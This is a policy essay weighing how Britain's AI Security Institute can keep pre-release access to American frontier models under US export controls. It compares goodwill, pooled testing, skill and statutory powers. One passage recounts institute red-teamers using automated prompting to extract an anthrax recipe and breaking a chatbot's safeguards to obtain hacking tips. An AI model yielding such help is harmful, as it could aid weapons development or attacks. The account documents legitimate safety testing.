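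The obvious objection to staying close to Washington is that Britain's accommodating policy did not prevent the White House's request in September. A prime minister who depends on American favour also has to weigh any proposal that Washington might dislike against access to the next model. Andy Burnham, for example, wants a single set of global AI principles, which LBC describes as a possible point of contention with Trump.

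Supporters of staying close to Washington can reply that the request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan credited both the Dumfries House meeting and talks at the UN in New York. A government on bad terms with Washington might not have been able to arrange such talks. But this argument is about regaining lost access, and the institute can miss a release while ministers negotiate.

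### A second partner

The best example for advocates of hedging is from June, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply with its directive, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. No ally could have arranged an alternative in that time. In July the House of Commons science and technology committee concluded that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technologies, and criticised the government for having no framework for technology partnerships, as MLex reports.

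Two French members of the European Parliament from the same liberal group, both quoted by Schaefer, had reached a similar view in May, when the Commission could not get access to Mythos Preview. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin demanded access "on equal terms" and said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it saw. Sandro Gozi said Europe should not depend on private companies, or on decisions made elsewhere, to understand its own weaknesses.

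Equal access would have to come from Anthropic and, in practice, from Washington, so it would leave Europe just as dependent, though on better terms. Gozi's argument, by contrast, implies that Europe needs its own models or testing capacity. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that the matter went beyond testing because selective distribution of such models creates a bottleneck for access to their power. Large American banks already had Mythos, while European banks, many of them running old software, did not.

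Pooled testing among middle powers would be a more practical hedge than building a European rival to Claude. *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), considers how the UK institute and the EU AI Office, whose mandates overlap, could work together. It uses four levels of engagement, which are collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. A graded approach suits them because the EU AI Office enforces a law against the developers that the UK institute tests by invitation. They could build tests together and still keep a developer's confidential material separate.

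On 30 November 2026, Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of the institute to other countries, which came closest to an official offer of pooled testing. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which contains the statement, gives no details of who could use the institute's services or how.

Pooled testers still need a model to test. Mistral, the best-known European developer, lags far behind the American companies, as Schaefer notes. Sharing could even reduce what companies give Britain, because a developer worried about leaks may prefer one foreign tester to a group.

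Advocates can reply that partners could divide up the work on models already on sale, which would save money and spread skills. They can also argue that several governments asking together would have more bargaining power than Britain alone because they represent more customers. This is a guess, and the extra customers would help little during an export ban, when the developer could not sell to any of them.

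### Skill and discretion

Harry Law's comparison of the UK institute with the AI Office rests on the broader argument that developers share models because they get something useful in return, whatever they think of the tester's government.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, describes how the British institute tests companies' models. Four of its experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. The same team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to provide hacking tips. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said the companies try to fix the problems and report back. According to Granados Hernández, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5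 that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

A comparison with the US centre is stronger evidence, because both bodies test American models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with finding none. The documents probably understate the centre's work, since it may have reported some findings privately, but they still show that the companies found the British testers useful enough to credit in public.

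Discretion also matters. Mint's column *AI oversight* says the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and praises the institute's lack of commercial conflicts and its distance from Silicon Valley.

If access depends on skill, the AI Office could earn it by recruiting as Britain's institute did. According to Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, the institute offered technical experts double the normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and used a faster approval process for recruitment. The AI Office's technology specialists, by contrast, have contracts that come up for renewal every year and end after six years at most. Farrell, who works for the think tank Pour Demain, wants the Commission to offer permanent posts.

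But Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1, although its institute was as skilled in September as it had been in April. Transformer's account of the June directive also suggests that skill is not enough. The US centre had excellent staff and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president.

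The reply is that an institute's skill gives developers a reason to ask Washington for permission, and makes the institute their natural first choice once they get it. That seems right, and OpenAI gave Britain GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of the White House changing its mind. But skill has much more effect on which foreign tester a developer chooses than on whether the developer is free to choose one.

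### Defenders of the present British model

The institute's defenders mostly point to its skill. Rishi Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Granados Hernández concluded that London was, for now, the best place for an independent appraisal of a dangerous model, but admitted that the institute cannot impose decisions on governments or companies. Google, one of the companies the institute tests, sponsored her fellowship at the think tank.

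Ministers defended the arrangement for similar reasons. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the institute's role was scientific research and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually play a part, but that the institute already received recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A month later he said ministers would look at regulation if necessary and should not be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

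This was a reasonable defence while access was reliable. It became weaker in September, when the mechanism turned out to matter.

### A legal right to test

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an AI bill and a single regulator. It complained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law mostly applies once someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers.

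The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, goes further on access. The MPs argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a developer and the government disagree about safety. They wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator would be able to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence.

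Other reformers want the institute to become the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed this in a briefing for politicians. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed it too, along with a ban on pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most mental work. The Tony Blair Institute describes an earlier, more limited government plan that would have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control.

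The committee's proposal for a separate regulator would better protect the institute's access to unreleased models. Developers now share these models with Davies and his colleagues knowing that the testers cannot punish them, and they would probably share less with a body that could ban their products. The separation would be incomplete, though, because the regulator would rely on the institute's findings and developers would know it.

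Farrell wants to combine British expertise with European law. He also wants the EU to require official authorisation before the most advanced models go on sale, as it does for medicines and aircraft. The AI Act already requires checks before sale for some high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use, but not for the models with the greatest potential for harm.

### If Washington forbids the export

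The committee acknowledged that the main weakness of a British law is that most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain or the EU can make access a condition of selling there, but that condition cannot cancel an American order.

If US and EU demands conflicted, a developer would almost certainly obey Washington. In a June letter, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreigners access without a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rather than risk a breach. The AI Act's fine for refusing access would have little influence, since a company that Washington barred from exporting a model could not sell it in Europe anyway.

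Neither sending British testers to San Francisco nor hiring Americans to test from London would have helped in June, because the directive covered both foreigners inside the United States and exports to any destination abroad. A copy of the model already held in Britain would have kept running, but Lutnick's order also covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so Washington could have claimed control over how the institute used the copy.

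A legal duty to test models before release would be more useful against informal pressure, such as the September request. If British or EU law had imposed one, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that waiting would delay their sales abroad. A regulator could also have required tests before Fable 5 returned to its users on 1 July, although British and European customers would have had to wait longer. But a duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain or the EU would not have covered Mythos 5.1.

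The legal basis for the directive is disputed. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied partly on rules about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to every foreigner. He also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, and a bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access.

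The kind of access allies should seek depends partly on how easily the United States could block it. Washington has the weakest legal case for blocking remote access, which is what the British institute usually gets. Europe's strongest power is the Commission's ability to demand weights and source code, and testers would learn more from those. But sending them to Brussels looks much more like an ordinary export, so this power is the easiest for the United States to block.

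American law may matter more to the allies than their own laws. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) warns that one-off decisions by letter can build up into a framework nobody designed. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he recorded Anthropic's promise to coordinate with the government on future models, which the Atlantic Council notes was negotiated privately. The Council wants Congress to create a clear public process. A statute exempting allied government testers would protect the British institute better than anything Parliament could pass, but the Council is concerned with American developers, so the allies would have to lobby for the exemption themselves.

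The committee's longer-term answer is an international convention, and it has asked for evidence on the idea before Britain's G20 presidency. A convention would also need American consent.

### Work that does not need early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should develop work that does not depend on it. They do not want it to stop testing unreleased models. Their proposals include:

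- Making Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, the industry standard. Several other national institutes already use it.
- Helping to set the requirements for firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which accredits testing and certification bodies, could then certify firms that meet them.
- Joining the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in long-term research on verification, or on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

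The first two would support an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. Certification would be a large change for the institute, which has refused to certify AI systems since it was founded, and ministers would have to widen its remit. Certifying the testers rather than the models would be less risky.

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton thinks that tools for checking whether developers or countries are keeping an agreement, such as one to slow AI development, could give Britain important international leverage "within just a few weeks". That timeline is hard to believe, because a verification tool has no diplomatic value until rivals trust it and have an agreement to verify. Verification makes more sense as a research programme over several years, and Britain's distance from both the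 American and Chinese industries could help.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading the technical staff too thin and do not want the institute to become a research funder, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project and other grants. A greater problem is that the new work also depends, in the long run, on access to developers' models. Governments and firms want the institute's tools and standards partly because its staff have tested the newest models, and that experience would be out of date within a year or two if developers stopped sharing new models.

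### Where the four positions predict different outcomes

Much of the record fits more than one explanation because Britain had both American goodwill and the most experienced testers. Cases where a country has only one of these, or where the law and American pressure conflict, would be more informative. The table lists four possible events and the outcome expected under each position.

| Event | Goodwill | Wider partnerships | Skill | Legal power |
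|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington restricts another model | Exemptions go first to friendly governments | Allies that pool their testing lose least | Exemptions go first to the best testers | Voluntary access stops; a legal duty helps only if the restriction is informal |
| Japan's institute doubles in size and stays on good terms with Washington | Early access comes quickly | Access depends on joint arrangements | Early access comes only after it builds a testing record | Access stays irregular without a duty |
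| The AI Office hires strong testers while relations with Washington stay poor | Little early access | Progress comes through joint work with Britain | Developers begin to offer models | Access comes through formal demands |
| Britain passes a law requiring access, against American wishes | Access shrinks | Access holds up better if the EU backs Britain | Little changes | Reluctant developers begin to comply |

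The third event may come first, since the AI Office already has its powers and expects to hire more enforcement staff in 2027. It will be hard to interpret, because the office will be gaining skill and using its legal powers at the same time. If a developer offered the office an unreleased model before any formal request, that would support the argument from skill, whereas complying only after a legal demand would support the argument from law. If Washington blocked the access in either case, supporters of both arguments would have to concede that American permission came first.
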